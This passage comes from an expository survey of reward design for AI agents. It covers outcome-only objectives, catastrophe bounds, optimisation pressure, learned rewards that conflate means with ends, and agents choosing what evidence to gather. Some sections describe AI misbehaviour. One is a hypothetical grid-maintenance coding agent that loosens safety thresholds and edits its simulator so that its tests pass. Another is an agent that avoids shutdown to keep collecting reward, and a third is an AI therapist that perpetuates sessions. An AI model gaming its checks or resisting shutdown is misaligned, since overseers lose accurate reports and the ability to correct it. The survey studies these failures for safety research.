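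Revising the objective requires the designer to observe the attributes she left out and to know how much she currently cares about each. It also requires an agent that doesn't interfere with the revisions. And it changes the game, since she no longer has to commit to v before the agent starts work.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

Even a designer who can mention every attribute may be unable to supply enough information. Marklund and colleagues study this limit in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. With such an objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is free to use any method.

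One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could add a rule against either trick once she knew about it, but she can't list every trick in advance.

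Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two levels of value. The higher level, the contemporary value, is the best the designer can expect from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of her preferences. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network typically falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower level, the primordial value, is what she can expect when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to her preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world to get a high score, and the result could look nothing like the world she knows.

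### How many bits would prevent a catastrophe

Suppose a traveller sends an agent to book a room in a city she doesn't know, with a list of hotels she would accept. If only one hotel in a thousand has a vacancy, the agent will have to try about a thousand, so the traveller needs to know the names of about that many acceptable hotels.

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem has the same logic. Let t be the safety threshold and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that goes with it. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent which aimed for it would succeed. If the designer's value is at least t, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about her preferences:

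(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The factor 1/p corresponds to the length of the list. The expression in brackets corresponds to the information needed for each entry, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Any method of specifying the objective must supply this information, whether the designer writes code or trains a reward model on human choices.

If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which many designers could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They also suggest that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

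The estimate of terabytes looks too high. According to the paper, the expression in brackets measures roughly how many bits it takes to identify some safe history, which depends on the proportion of histories that are safe. If half of all histories were safe, one bit would be enough, however long the histories were. It takes terabytes only if safe histories are almost as rare as one particular history. Nobody has measured this proportion for a real system, so the theorem shows what the required number of bits depends on, but not that the number is too large to achieve.

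The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. The traveller couldn't tell her agent to look for somewhere quiet near the station, because nothing she liked about one hotel would apply to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because outcomes in the same group will be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

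For hotels, this would mean that either every hotel in a district had a room or none did. If vacancies were independent, a district of a thousand hotels would have at least one room about 63% of the time, and a short instruction naming a few districts would be enough. Grouping therefore helps less when similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about what is good from knowing what is attainable. But people use fuses, locks and passwords to make bad outcomes hard to reach, so the difficulty of reaching an outcome can be evidence that it is bad. A very capable agent might get past these safeguards, so this objection is weaker for the agents the theorem is about than for the ordinary faults that today's safeguards are meant to prevent.

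The restriction to outcomes also matters. "Do nothing" is a very short instruction, and in the grid example it would preserve the contemporary value. The designer can't give it if her objective must score outcomes, because she doesn't know what outcome doing nothing would lead to.

The designer can escape this restriction by scoring some actions directly. *RLVP* (2026) recommends keeping the reward for the outcome and adding penalties for specific bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. An agent trained on penalties alone falls into what the paper calls an "inaction trap", avoiding every penalty but accomplishing nothing. The act-or-pass agent does the same when its loss is above 36. For the electricity grid, a penalty for editing the simulator would rule out one trick, but the designer would still have to think of the others.

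### Why a less capable agent can be worth more

Marklund and colleagues' other main result is that the designer can benefit from a poor objective if she limits how hard the agent pursues it. In their model, the agent starts from a default mixture of policies and is penalised for moving away from it. The optimisation pressure λ sets how much the agent's score matters relative to this penalty. To balance the two, the agent multiplies each policy's default probability by e^(λ × the policy's score), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

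For example, 1,000 policies might look equally good before the agent learns about its environment, even though 500 are worth 0.6 to the designer, 499 are worth 0.4, and one is ruinous and worth −1. The objective gives the ruinous policy a score of 1 but scores the other 999 correctly.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the ruinous policy | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
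| 10 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |

At a pressure of 5, the agent mostly shifts from ordinary policies worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6. As the pressure rises, it picks the ruinous policy more often, and with unlimited pressure it would always do so.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some pressure above zero, combined with some objective, beats the contemporary value however few bits the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that the best default policies sometimes differ in how well they serve her. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which may be tiny with very little information, or the pressure at which she should stop. In the table, a pressure of 10 is already worse than none, and she couldn't discover this from the agent's score, which keeps rising.

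Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop its training early. Both methods also restrict the good the agent can do. Marklund and colleagues, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, therefore suggest that the agent should keep learning what the designer wants after it starts work.

### Keeping the objective close to the original

Another approach limits how far the designer can move the objective from an original reward function. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* considers a designer who wants an agent to avoid forbidden actions. She chooses new rewards to stay close to the original ones and to make the agent perform well by the original ones, with a weight setting the trade-off between these aims. Every policy that scores close to the highest under the new rewards must avoid the forbidden actions.

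The solution is easy to find when actions don't affect what happens later. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for crossing the grass, 6 for taking the path and 2 for standing still. The designer forbids crossing the grass and wants the path to have the highest reward by a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the reward for the grass to 7.5 and raises the one for the path to 8.5. When actions do affect later events, even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

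The paper gives two reasons to penalise distance: the designer may have to pay for the incentives, or she may be an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Neither applies to a designer who can set any reward for free, and the penalty can lead to worse behaviour. In one of the paper's experiments, the search algorithm produces rewards that send the agent to a goal worth 5 when another permitted goal is worth 10, because the agent needs a smaller incentive to go to the poorer one.

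In the two-task example, a small penalty for each unit of distance from the true loss would lead the designer to choose a loss just above 2.25. This is as good as any other loss up to 36 if she is right about the agent, but it leaves little room for error. With a loss of 2.3, an agent whose prior was 0.91 instead of 0.9 would act after every signal on the offers it likes, while with a loss of 10 it would still wait for a good signal. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* requires forbidden actions to do worse by a clear margin, which gives some protection against such errors.

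Later work often drops the penalty for distance. *RDA* (2026) judges a reward function only by how well the resulting policy follows the designer's instruction. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, starts with a set of permitted reward functions and chooses the most informative one, meaning the one that helps the agent learn fastest. In one version, only a few states may carry a reward, so that people can understand and check the result. The new rewards may differ greatly in size from the original ones, but any policy that is optimal under the new rewards must also be optimal under the original ones, a property Devidze calls invariance.

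Invariance protects a designer who shares the agent's beliefs and only wants it to learn faster. When their beliefs differ, invariance can preserve behaviour that she needs to change. The act-or-pass agent with a prior of 0.9 believes that acting after every signal is optimal under the original rewards. If she checked invariance by the agent's beliefs, she would accept only reward functions that preserved this policy, at an expected loss of 0.5 per decision. If she used her own beliefs instead, she would learn nothing about what the agent would do. She needs every policy that is optimal under v by the agent's beliefs to be optimal under u by hers.

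## When should the designer reward things she does not value in themselves?

The designer corrected the act-or-pass agent by exaggerating the loss in the bad state. She could instead penalize it for acting in either state. The agent with the 0.9 prior values acting at 0.92 after a good signal and 0.08 after a bad one. With a penalty of 0.5, it acts only after a good signal, and the designer expects the full payoff of 0.2.

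The designer cares about an action's result and has no objection to the action itself. She rewards or penalizes the action only because the agent misjudges its consequences. A similar argument may explain why people enjoy eating.

### Natural selection as the designer

Natural selection favours people who leave descendants, yet people want many other things. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this by treating nature as the designer. Mutations produce people with different tastes, and the tastes that lead to the most descendants spread. Nature has no beliefs or plans, but the result is the same as if a designer had picked the tastes with the highest W(v).

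Their model has a single decision. A person can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or reject it. Success, which means surviving long enough to reproduce, has probability p if he accepts and q if he rejects. He sees a noisy signal of each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same fixed rule. He gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an extra y from accepting, so he accepts if

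y + (his estimate of p) − (his estimate of q) > 0

If the agent interprets his signals correctly, the best choice is y = 0, which copies nature's objective exactly. But if he applies a single rule to two signals of different reliability, the rule can't suit both, and a nonzero y can make up for some of the error.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the person sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but his signal about q is noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and he treats it as accurate. When his two estimates are equal, p is 1/2 on average, which is more than q, so he should accept. The best bonus for accepting is 1/3.

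| Behaviour | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Always rejects | 33.3% |
| Always accepts | 50.0% |
| Follows his estimates, with no bonus | 50.0% |
| Follows his estimates, with a bonus of 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Accepts whenever p is above 1/3 | 55.6% |

The bonus makes up for a little under half of the loss from his misreading. Better beliefs would make up for all of it, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can produce a taste far more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots more than others do, those whose level of liking serves them best will have more descendants, without anyone being born knowing about vitamin A. They note that a description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what we know about nutrition would take thousands.

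### Only the close decisions matter

The best bonus makes the person indifferent exactly when someone who read the same signals correctly would be indifferent. The same rule gives the right charge for the act-or-pass agent when the signal can have any strength. The designer is indifferent when the evidence favours the good state by 2 to 1. At that point the agent's odds on the good state are 18 to 1 and it values acting at 0.84, so the designer should charge it 0.84 for acting.

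The average error is therefore a poor guide to the best bonus. Suppose the true advantage of accepting is always 0.1 plus half the person's estimate. His estimate is usually around 0.6, when the true advantage is 0.4, so he usually overrates the option. A designer who looked only at this average would discourage him from accepting, even though he is right to accept in those cases. He makes mistakes only when his estimate is between −0.2 and 0, because he rejects although the true advantage is positive. At an estimate of −0.1, for instance, it is 0.05. A bonus of 0.2 for accepting corrects these mistakes and is therefore best, even though he overrates the option on average.

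The bonus also grows as his estimates become less informative. If the truth were 0.1 plus only a tenth of his estimate, the best bonus would be 1, equal to the utility of success. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't stop ourselves blinking for more than a few seconds, since we're unlikely to have good evidence that we should. But a useful action needs no bonus if the agent already understands what it leads to. Someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

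### One taste for two situations

The designer with two kinds of offer had to use the same loss for both. A taste for steak has the same limitation, because it affects a person both when he is deciding whether to hunt and when he has a steak in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that he judges the value of hunting more accurately than the value of eating, because he can observe where the animals are but can't tell from years of plenty whether a famine is coming. If his estimates about hunting are correct, the best bonus for hunting is zero, and if his estimates about eating are like those in the previous example, the best bonus for eating is 0.2.

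A penalty of 0.2 for leaving a visible steak uneaten deals with both situations, because it encourages him to eat at the table and has no effect on the hunt, where no steak is in sight. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that such a penalty is useful unless the same bonus happens to be right in both situations. They think this explains why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

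The penalty has a side effect that the one-decision model does not cover. A person who feels worse for refusing a steak has a reason to stay out of the restaurant, even if he knows he would refuse. An AI agent with a similar objective would have a reason to avoid seeing its options.

In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) apply the idea to choices over time. People tend to choose as though the consequences will affect their happiness more than they actually do. Robson and Samuelson argue that this gap may solve a design problem. If utility adjusts to past experience, someone who foresees the adjustment has distorted reasons for acting now, and choosing by a separate set of utilities reduces the distortion.

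### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned nature's problem into a computer search. They fix a learning agent, a set of reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness, which corresponds to W(v). The designer simulates the agent's response instead of deriving it. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), studies this search.

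Singh and colleagues' first agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal satisfies it for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. It learns by trial and error over 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

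The best of these reward functions gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Only reward functions that penalised thirst beat the best one that ignored it, and only a narrow range of penalties did well. Under some of the other penalties, the agent was free of thirst far more of the time but neglected to eat.

A reward that copied the designer's own values, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Lowering both rewards by the same amount helped, although adding a constant makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility. It helped here because this agent starts with value estimates near zero, so after a few small negative rewards, the actions it hasn't tried look better than those it has.

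In a second experiment, the food was in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function gave more reward for half-open boxes, so the agent had learned to open them by the time food appeared.

### How much the faithful copy loses

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured the gain from such rewards for agents with specific faults. In three of their experiments, an agent hunts for worms, planning far ahead but using a mistaken or incomplete model of its surroundings. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

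| The agent's fault | Random moves | Faithful copy | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't see a worm until it reaches it | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| It can't tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| It doesn't realise that the wind depends on where the worm is | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The reference agent in the first row tracks where the worm might be, and the reference agents in the other two rows simply avoid the difficult square or squares.

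The second row shows how a faithful copy of the designer's objective can go wrong. The shortest route to the worm runs through a dark room whose two squares look the same to the agent. The agent enters, comes out on the side it entered from, and tries again, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward function penalises the agent for being where its predictions have been poor, so the agent takes the longer route. The designer doesn't care whether the agent predicts well, but this penalty increases the number of worms it gets more than sixfold.

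In another experiment, the agent's only fault is that it plans too few steps ahead. It needs to plan eight steps ahead to be sure of seeing its next worm. If it plans fewer, it is sometimes too far from the worm to see any reward, and wanders. A bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it move more systematically. At some depths, the bonus helped as much as planning two more steps. It made no difference to an agent that didn't plan at all, or to one that planned eight steps or more, which already did as well as possible with a faithful copy of the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

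These agents were tiny, and the designer could test each reward function on the actual agent in its actual environment, which was a great advantage. The results depended less on exact tuning than those of the thirst experiment. In the windy world, the reward function tuned for the dark room earned 78.2, close to the 80.6 earned by the one tuned for the windy world.

### A shorter horizon than the designer's own

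The designer can also choose how much the agent cares about the future. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, which gives it a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The horizon is 100 steps if γ is 0.99 and 2.5 steps if γ is 0.6. Giving the agent a lower discount factor than her own makes it value promptness more than she does.

An objective that differs from the designer's own can help if the agent has learned about the world from little data. Suppose one action pays £1 today and the other pays nothing today. Each also has a one-half chance of bringing £3 tomorrow, so the first action is better by £1. An agent that estimates these chances from two trials of each action will wrongly choose the second whenever it brought the £3 more often in those trials, which happens 31% of the time. If the agent's objective counts tomorrow's money at 30% of its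 value, it never makes this mistake, because even the largest possible difference between its estimates is then worth only 90p.

With 20 trials of each action, an agent that counts tomorrow's money in full makes the mistake only about 2% of the time, so a short horizon can prevent few mistakes. If the chances were really 10% for the first action and 90% for the second, the short horizon would do harm, because the second action would be better by £1.40 and the short-sighted agent would never choose it.

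Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a bound on the agent's loss with two terms. The first measures the loss from neglecting the future, and falls to zero as the agent's discount factor γ approaches the designer's. The second measures the loss from errors in the agent's model, and rises with γ but shrinks as the agent gets more data.

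They compare the second effect to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. When the rewards are known and γ is zero, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever it believes about the future. As γ approaches 1, more policies could be optimal under some set of beliefs. With ten states and two actions, the number grows from one to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024, so errors in the beliefs can mislead the agent in more ways.

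Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a designer's discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for the agent rose as they gave it more data, but even with the most data it averaged less than about 0.65. They found the same pattern in a planning program that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of futures. The best distance to look ahead increased with the number of futures it simulated.

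The designer can use data to choose the agent's planning horizon, which is set by the discount factor. Jiang and colleagues split the data into parts, had the agent plan from some of them and scored its plans on the rest. The discount factor that scored best came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives a bound that also depends on the structure of the problem. If the agent's actions don't affect which states come next, as when a service's recommendations today have no effect on tomorrow's results, it loses nothing by considering only immediate rewards. The analysis also suggests that a short horizon does less harm when the agent sees only part of the state, provided its policy still suits the states it can't see. They offer the bound as a guide rather than a formula, because calculating it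 requires the true model, which the agent lacks.

### When the agent stops at the means

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals in their reinforcement learning textbook, because the agent might achieve them without achieving the real goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) cite this advice in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and show that an agent can behave very badly when the designer rewards subgoals even slightly.

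Their main example has three states: the common state, the means and the goal. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. It then reaches the means, where the reward is −1 and it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward, say 100, and then returns the agent to the common state. An agent that always tries to move on spends 98% of its time in the common state and receives an average reward of 0.97 per step, the highest possible. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1, the lowest possible.

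The value of a state is the total reward the best policy obtains from that state onward. The means to a goal has almost as high a value as the goal itself, because an agent that has reached the means has already done the most difficult steps.

| | Common state | Means | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| 95% reward and 5% value | 0 | 3.9 | 99.95 |

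Suppose the agent receives the mixture in the last row and maximises its long-run average. The agent averages 3.9 per step if it stays at the means and about 1.0 if it moves on, because a visit to the goal involves a long wait in the common state. So it stays, and the designer gets −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals (1 − β) × reward + β × value. They prove that, for any minimum degree above zero, every policy that maximises a reward function conflated to at least that degree earns −1 if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

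By the theorem, any given degree of conflation is disastrous in some environment. But in any given environment, a slight enough conflation does no harm. With the numbers above, the agent stays at the means only if β is above about 2%. This threshold is roughly the chance of leaving the common state plus the reciprocal of the goal's reward, and both terms can be arbitrarily small.

### How value gets into the reward

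A designer may deliberately reward the means to what she values, to speed up learning. She may also do this by accident if she learns the reward function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, her assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that can't tell which reason she has will keep cooking vegetables.

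They prove that a common learning method can make this error completely. The method assumes that people judge a short sequence of events only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what the sequence will lead to, and the data compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns value instead of reward, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, with a 1% chance of leaving the common state, the agent then stays at the means whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.01. With longer sequences, the method learns a blend of value and reward.

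Marklund and colleagues report a case from a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The reward function it had learned from human feedback gave it reward for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that in a good session the patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist might keep arranging one-minute successes indefinitely.

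They describe a less familiar reason an agent might avoid being switched off. If a person wants the agent to shut down, and the agent receives some reward for each step in that direction, it may stay on so that it can keep taking such steps. The usual worry is that an agent will stay on because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

In these cases, as in the example, the agent can't often visit the most rewarding state but can linger in a valuable, unrewarding one. Marklund and colleagues expect conflation to be dangerous wherever both conditions hold, but they have proved it only for the three-state example. They also accept that a reward function learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

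### The same reward for a weaker and a stronger agent

Rewarding the means helped Sorg and colleagues' agents but ruins the agent's performance in the three-state example, because the agents differ in how well they plan. Putting a short-sighted agent in the same three states makes this clear.

Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and picks the action with the higher expected reward in the next state. With the true rewards, it never tries to leave the common state, because it sees only a 1% chance of losing 1. With the mixture, it sees a 1% chance of gaining 3.9, so it tries to leave. Once it reaches the means, staying would earn another 3.9 and the goal nearly 100, so it moves on to the goal and the designer gets her first-best value.

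An agent that looks two steps ahead does the opposite. At the means, the mixture gives it about 104 for staying one more step and then moving to the goal, and about 100 for moving at once and then returning to the common state. So it stays, and because it makes the same comparison at every step, it never moves. With the true rewards, waiting would reduce its total by 1, so it moves at once.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Designer's average with the true rewards | Designer's average with the mixture |
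|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.97 |
| Two | 0.97 | −1 |
| No limit | 0.97 | −1 |

A designer who tested the mixture only on the one-step agent would find nothing wrong. If she then installed a better planner and kept the mixture as the objective, her average would fall from 0.97 to −1. With the faithful copy, the same change would raise her average from 0 to 0.97. She should prefer the mixture only if she is at least 67% sure that the agent looks one step ahead rather than two.

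Humans have arguably gone through such an upgrade. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that old appetites conflict with modern conditions, in which food is abundant and people know much more about diet. A strong taste for food helped people who couldn't judge the risk of famine, and it still influences people even though they can now judge that risk.

### Bonuses that the agent has to give back

The designer can help the short-sighted agent without making the far-sighted one behave worse. She adds a reward of 5 for arriving at the means and subtracts 5 when the agent leaves. The one-step agent now tries to leave the common state, since arriving brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of only 1. At the means, it gets 95 for moving to the goal and −1 for staying, so it moves. The two-step agent gets 95 for moving at once and 94 for waiting a step, so it moves too. The added rewards cancel over a full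 cycle, so an agent with unlimited foresight behaves as it would with the true rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general method in 1999.

But this method can't correct every fault, because these rewards, like other invariant rewards, preserve the plan that a far-sighted agent already thinks best, even if its beliefs are wrong. If the designer penalized the agent for entering the dark room and cancelled the penalty when it left, it would keep going in. To stop it, she has to let the penalty stand and accept the risk that the agent will respond to it in ways she didn't intend.

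A designer who rewards things she does not value in themselves also has to offset those rewards exactly. Marklund and colleagues describe related work by Knox and others, in which each action is rewarded by how it compares with the best one available. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents that Knox and others trained on learned approximations of such rewards performed poorly in a set of test environments.

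A designer has more freedom if she can revise the objective as the agent improves. Devidze analyses a learner that starts by choosing at random. The designer first penalises only its worst action and gives every other action the maximum reward, including some she will later want the learner to abandon. Once the learner drops the worst action, that reward function no longer suits it, so she penalises the next worst, and so on.

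*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a reward function after the agent has begun to exploit it. People compare the trained agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, and the method changes the reward only for steps that the original reward function scored too high. In the three-state example, a single correction that lowers the reward for staying at the means would be enough. Marklund and colleagues warn that an AI therapist whose reward function is repaired case by case might find some other means to repeat.

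## What changes when the agent decides what to find out?

So far, the café agent has been given a forecast every evening. Suppose it now has to find its own evidence, by checking bookings or comparing weather services. Each check uses time or computing power, and the agent stops when another check no longer seems worth using more of either, so its objective and prior determine what it learns as well as what it orders.

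Letting the agent decide what to find out weakens the case for giving it the designer's own objective, even when the two share the same beliefs. The proof that no other objective does better assumes that the agent's signal is fixed. If a different objective leads the agent to gather better evidence, the designer may gain more from that evidence than she loses from the difference in objectives.

### A fee for finding out

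In the simplest example in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, and the minister can pay to learn which is right. The café's payoffs have the same form, because the right order is worth £80 more than the wrong one on both busy and quiet days. Suppose the agent can pay a fee to learn for certain whether tomorrow will be busy or quiet. The fee counts against the agent's objective but doesn't reduce the owner's profit.

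An agent that doesn't pay will place the order it thinks is more likely to be right. By its own estimate, paying is therefore worth £80 times the probability of the less likely kind of day. An agent that shares the owner's 40% prior for a busy day would pay up to £32, while the agent from the railway stations, with its 90% prior, would pay only up to £8. An agent with a 50% prior would pay the most, up to £40.

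If the fee is £35, the like-minded agent doesn't pay to look. It orders small every day, which is worth £96 to the owner. The agent with the 50% prior pays the fee, orders correctly every day and earns her £128. She does better with the agent that disagrees with her because it is less certain and so pays to look.

### Paying by the bit

Disagreement has a drawback that doesn't show up under an all-or-nothing fee but does when the agent can choose what kind of evidence to gather. The main model in *Optimally Biased Expertise* lets the agent choose any signal, with any reliability in each state, and charges the agent in proportion to the uncertainty the signal removes. Economists call this the Shannon model of rational inattention.

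The model measures uncertainty by entropy. If a belief gives one of two states probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.72 bits at 80% and zero at certainty. The cost of a signal is

price per bit × (entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the posterior)

Suppose information costs the café agent £40 a bit. The agent should then gather evidence until it is 80% sure which kind of day it is, and gather none if it starts out at least that sure. In general, it should stop when the odds it gives the likelier kind of day reach 2^(80/price) to 1, which is 4 to 1 at this price. The like-minded agent removes about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty, at a cost of £10.

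Agents with different priors stop gathering evidence at the same levels of confidence but reach them with different evidence. The table shows how often each agent orders correctly on each kind of day, and what the owner expects to earn given her own 40% prior.

| Agent's prior for a busy day | Orders large on busy days | Orders small on quiet days | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0% | 100% | £96.00 |
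| 40% | 67% | 89% | £112.00 |
| 45% | 74% | 85% | £112.43 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | £112.00 |
| 70% | 95% | 44% | £99.81 |
| 75% | 98% | 27% | £92.09 |
| 80% or more | 100% | 0% | £80.00 |

Each agent takes more care to be right on the kind of day it expects. The July 2025 revision of *Optimally Biased Expertise*, a working paper, calls this confirmatory learning.

When the forecast was free, an agent with any prior between 20% and 80% ordered as the owner would have. Now a prior of 70% costs the owner £12 a day, because the agent hardly looks for signs of a quiet day. With a prior of 75%, the agent still gathers evidence, but the owner would do better with a standing small order and no agent.

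### The prior she would choose

The owner's favourite agent in the table is slightly less sure than she is that the day will be quiet. To see why, let o be the agent's odds on a busy day. For an agent that gathers evidence, the chance of a large order on a busy day works out as (4/15)(4 − 1/o), and the chance of a small order on a quiet day as (4/15)(4 − o). The owner weights these by 0.4 and 0.6, so she wants o to make

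0.4/o + 0.6o

as small as possible. The solution is o² = 0.4/0.6. The agent's odds should be the square root of hers, which gives a prior of about 45%. *Optimally Biased Expertise* proves this square-root rule for any prior the principal might hold. A principal who is 70% sure of one state wants an agent who is about 60% sure of it. The price of evidence affects how much the agent learns but drops out of the rule.

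The rule makes little difference here. Replacing the like-minded agent with the ideal one earns the owner an extra 43p a day, whereas knowing in advance whether each day would be busy would earn her an extra £16. The gain is larger when a like-minded agent would gather almost no information. If the owner's prior for a busy day were 20%, the ideal agent would have a prior of one third and earn her £4.27 a day more than an agent that shared her prior. At £40 a bit, this is the most any owner could gain.

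With more than two states, the rule applies to each pair. Suppose there are three possible orders, each right for one kind of day, and the owner gives these kinds of day probabilities of 55%, 31% and 14%. At the same stakes and price, a like-minded agent never places the third order, because it doesn't find that kind of day worth investigating. The ideal agent, which has priors of 44%, 33% and 22%, sometimes places the third order.

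The paper also offers an evolutionary interpretation in which nature is the principal, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. If the effort of thinking doesn't count in natural selection, selection would favour people who overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones. Psychologists report this pattern in how people treat risks, although there are other explanations.

### Bonuses and scale

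A designer who can't choose the agent's prior can change its objective instead. *Optimally Biased Expertise* proves that, in this setting, a fixed bonus for each action can produce any behaviour that a change of prior can, and vice versa. If the café owner gives her like-minded agent a bonus of £7 for every large order, it gathers the same evidence and places the same orders as an agent with a 45% prior. The agent from the railway stations, which otherwise would not look at any evidence, also behaves this way if she charges it £63 for every large order. The paper favours hiring someone with the right beliefs because an employer, unlike the designer of an AI agent, would have to pay such bonuses.

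The equivalence depends on each state having one right action and all wrong actions being equally bad. The paper gives an example with other payoffs in which changing preferences achieves something that no change of prior can.

The owner can gain far more by changing the scale of the objective. Doubling every score made no difference when the signal was given, but now it lowers the cost of evidence relative to the stakes. The like-minded agent would then gather evidence until it was 94% sure, raising the owner's expected profit from £112 to £123.29.

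However, an agent with the doubled objective would use £26 of evidence a day instead of £10. If the owner pays for the evidence, she is left with £97 under the doubled objective and £102 under the faithful copy. Once her utility function includes the cost of evidence, the original proof again shows that she can do no better than a like-minded agent with a faithful copy of that function. She also no longer has her reasons for wanting a more uncertain agent. *Optimally Biased Expertise* assumes that the principal doesn't bear the cost, which it interprets mainly as the agent's mental effort. That assumption suits a minister better than an AI system whose computing time the designer pays for.

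Scale also matters for the belief-weighted utility. With a faithful copy, the agent from the railway stations would pay nothing for the original forecast, because the forecast never changes its order. With the belief-weighted utility, it will pay up to £16, which is exactly what the forecast is worth to the owner. But if the owner multiplies all the scores by 9/4, which restores the original busy-day figures, the agent will pay up to £36. Under the Shannon cost, even the unscaled weights don't make the agent gather the evidence that a like-minded agent would. The cost depends on the agent's own prior, and an agent that is already 90% sure has less uncertainty left to remove. Critics of the Shannon model object to this dependence on the prior.

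Forbidding actions is less useful here. In other models, banning a safe compromise can push an agent to find out which risky option is best, but *Optimally Biased Expertise* has no safe compromise to ban. Banning the action most likely to be right would make the agent study the others harder, but the principal would lose more when the banned action was the right one.

### Training a classifier on the costs of its errors

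Those results are theorems about ideal agents. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether a neural network learns better from the designer's objective or from a neutral one. In these experiments, the network learns during training, before it classifies any new cases.

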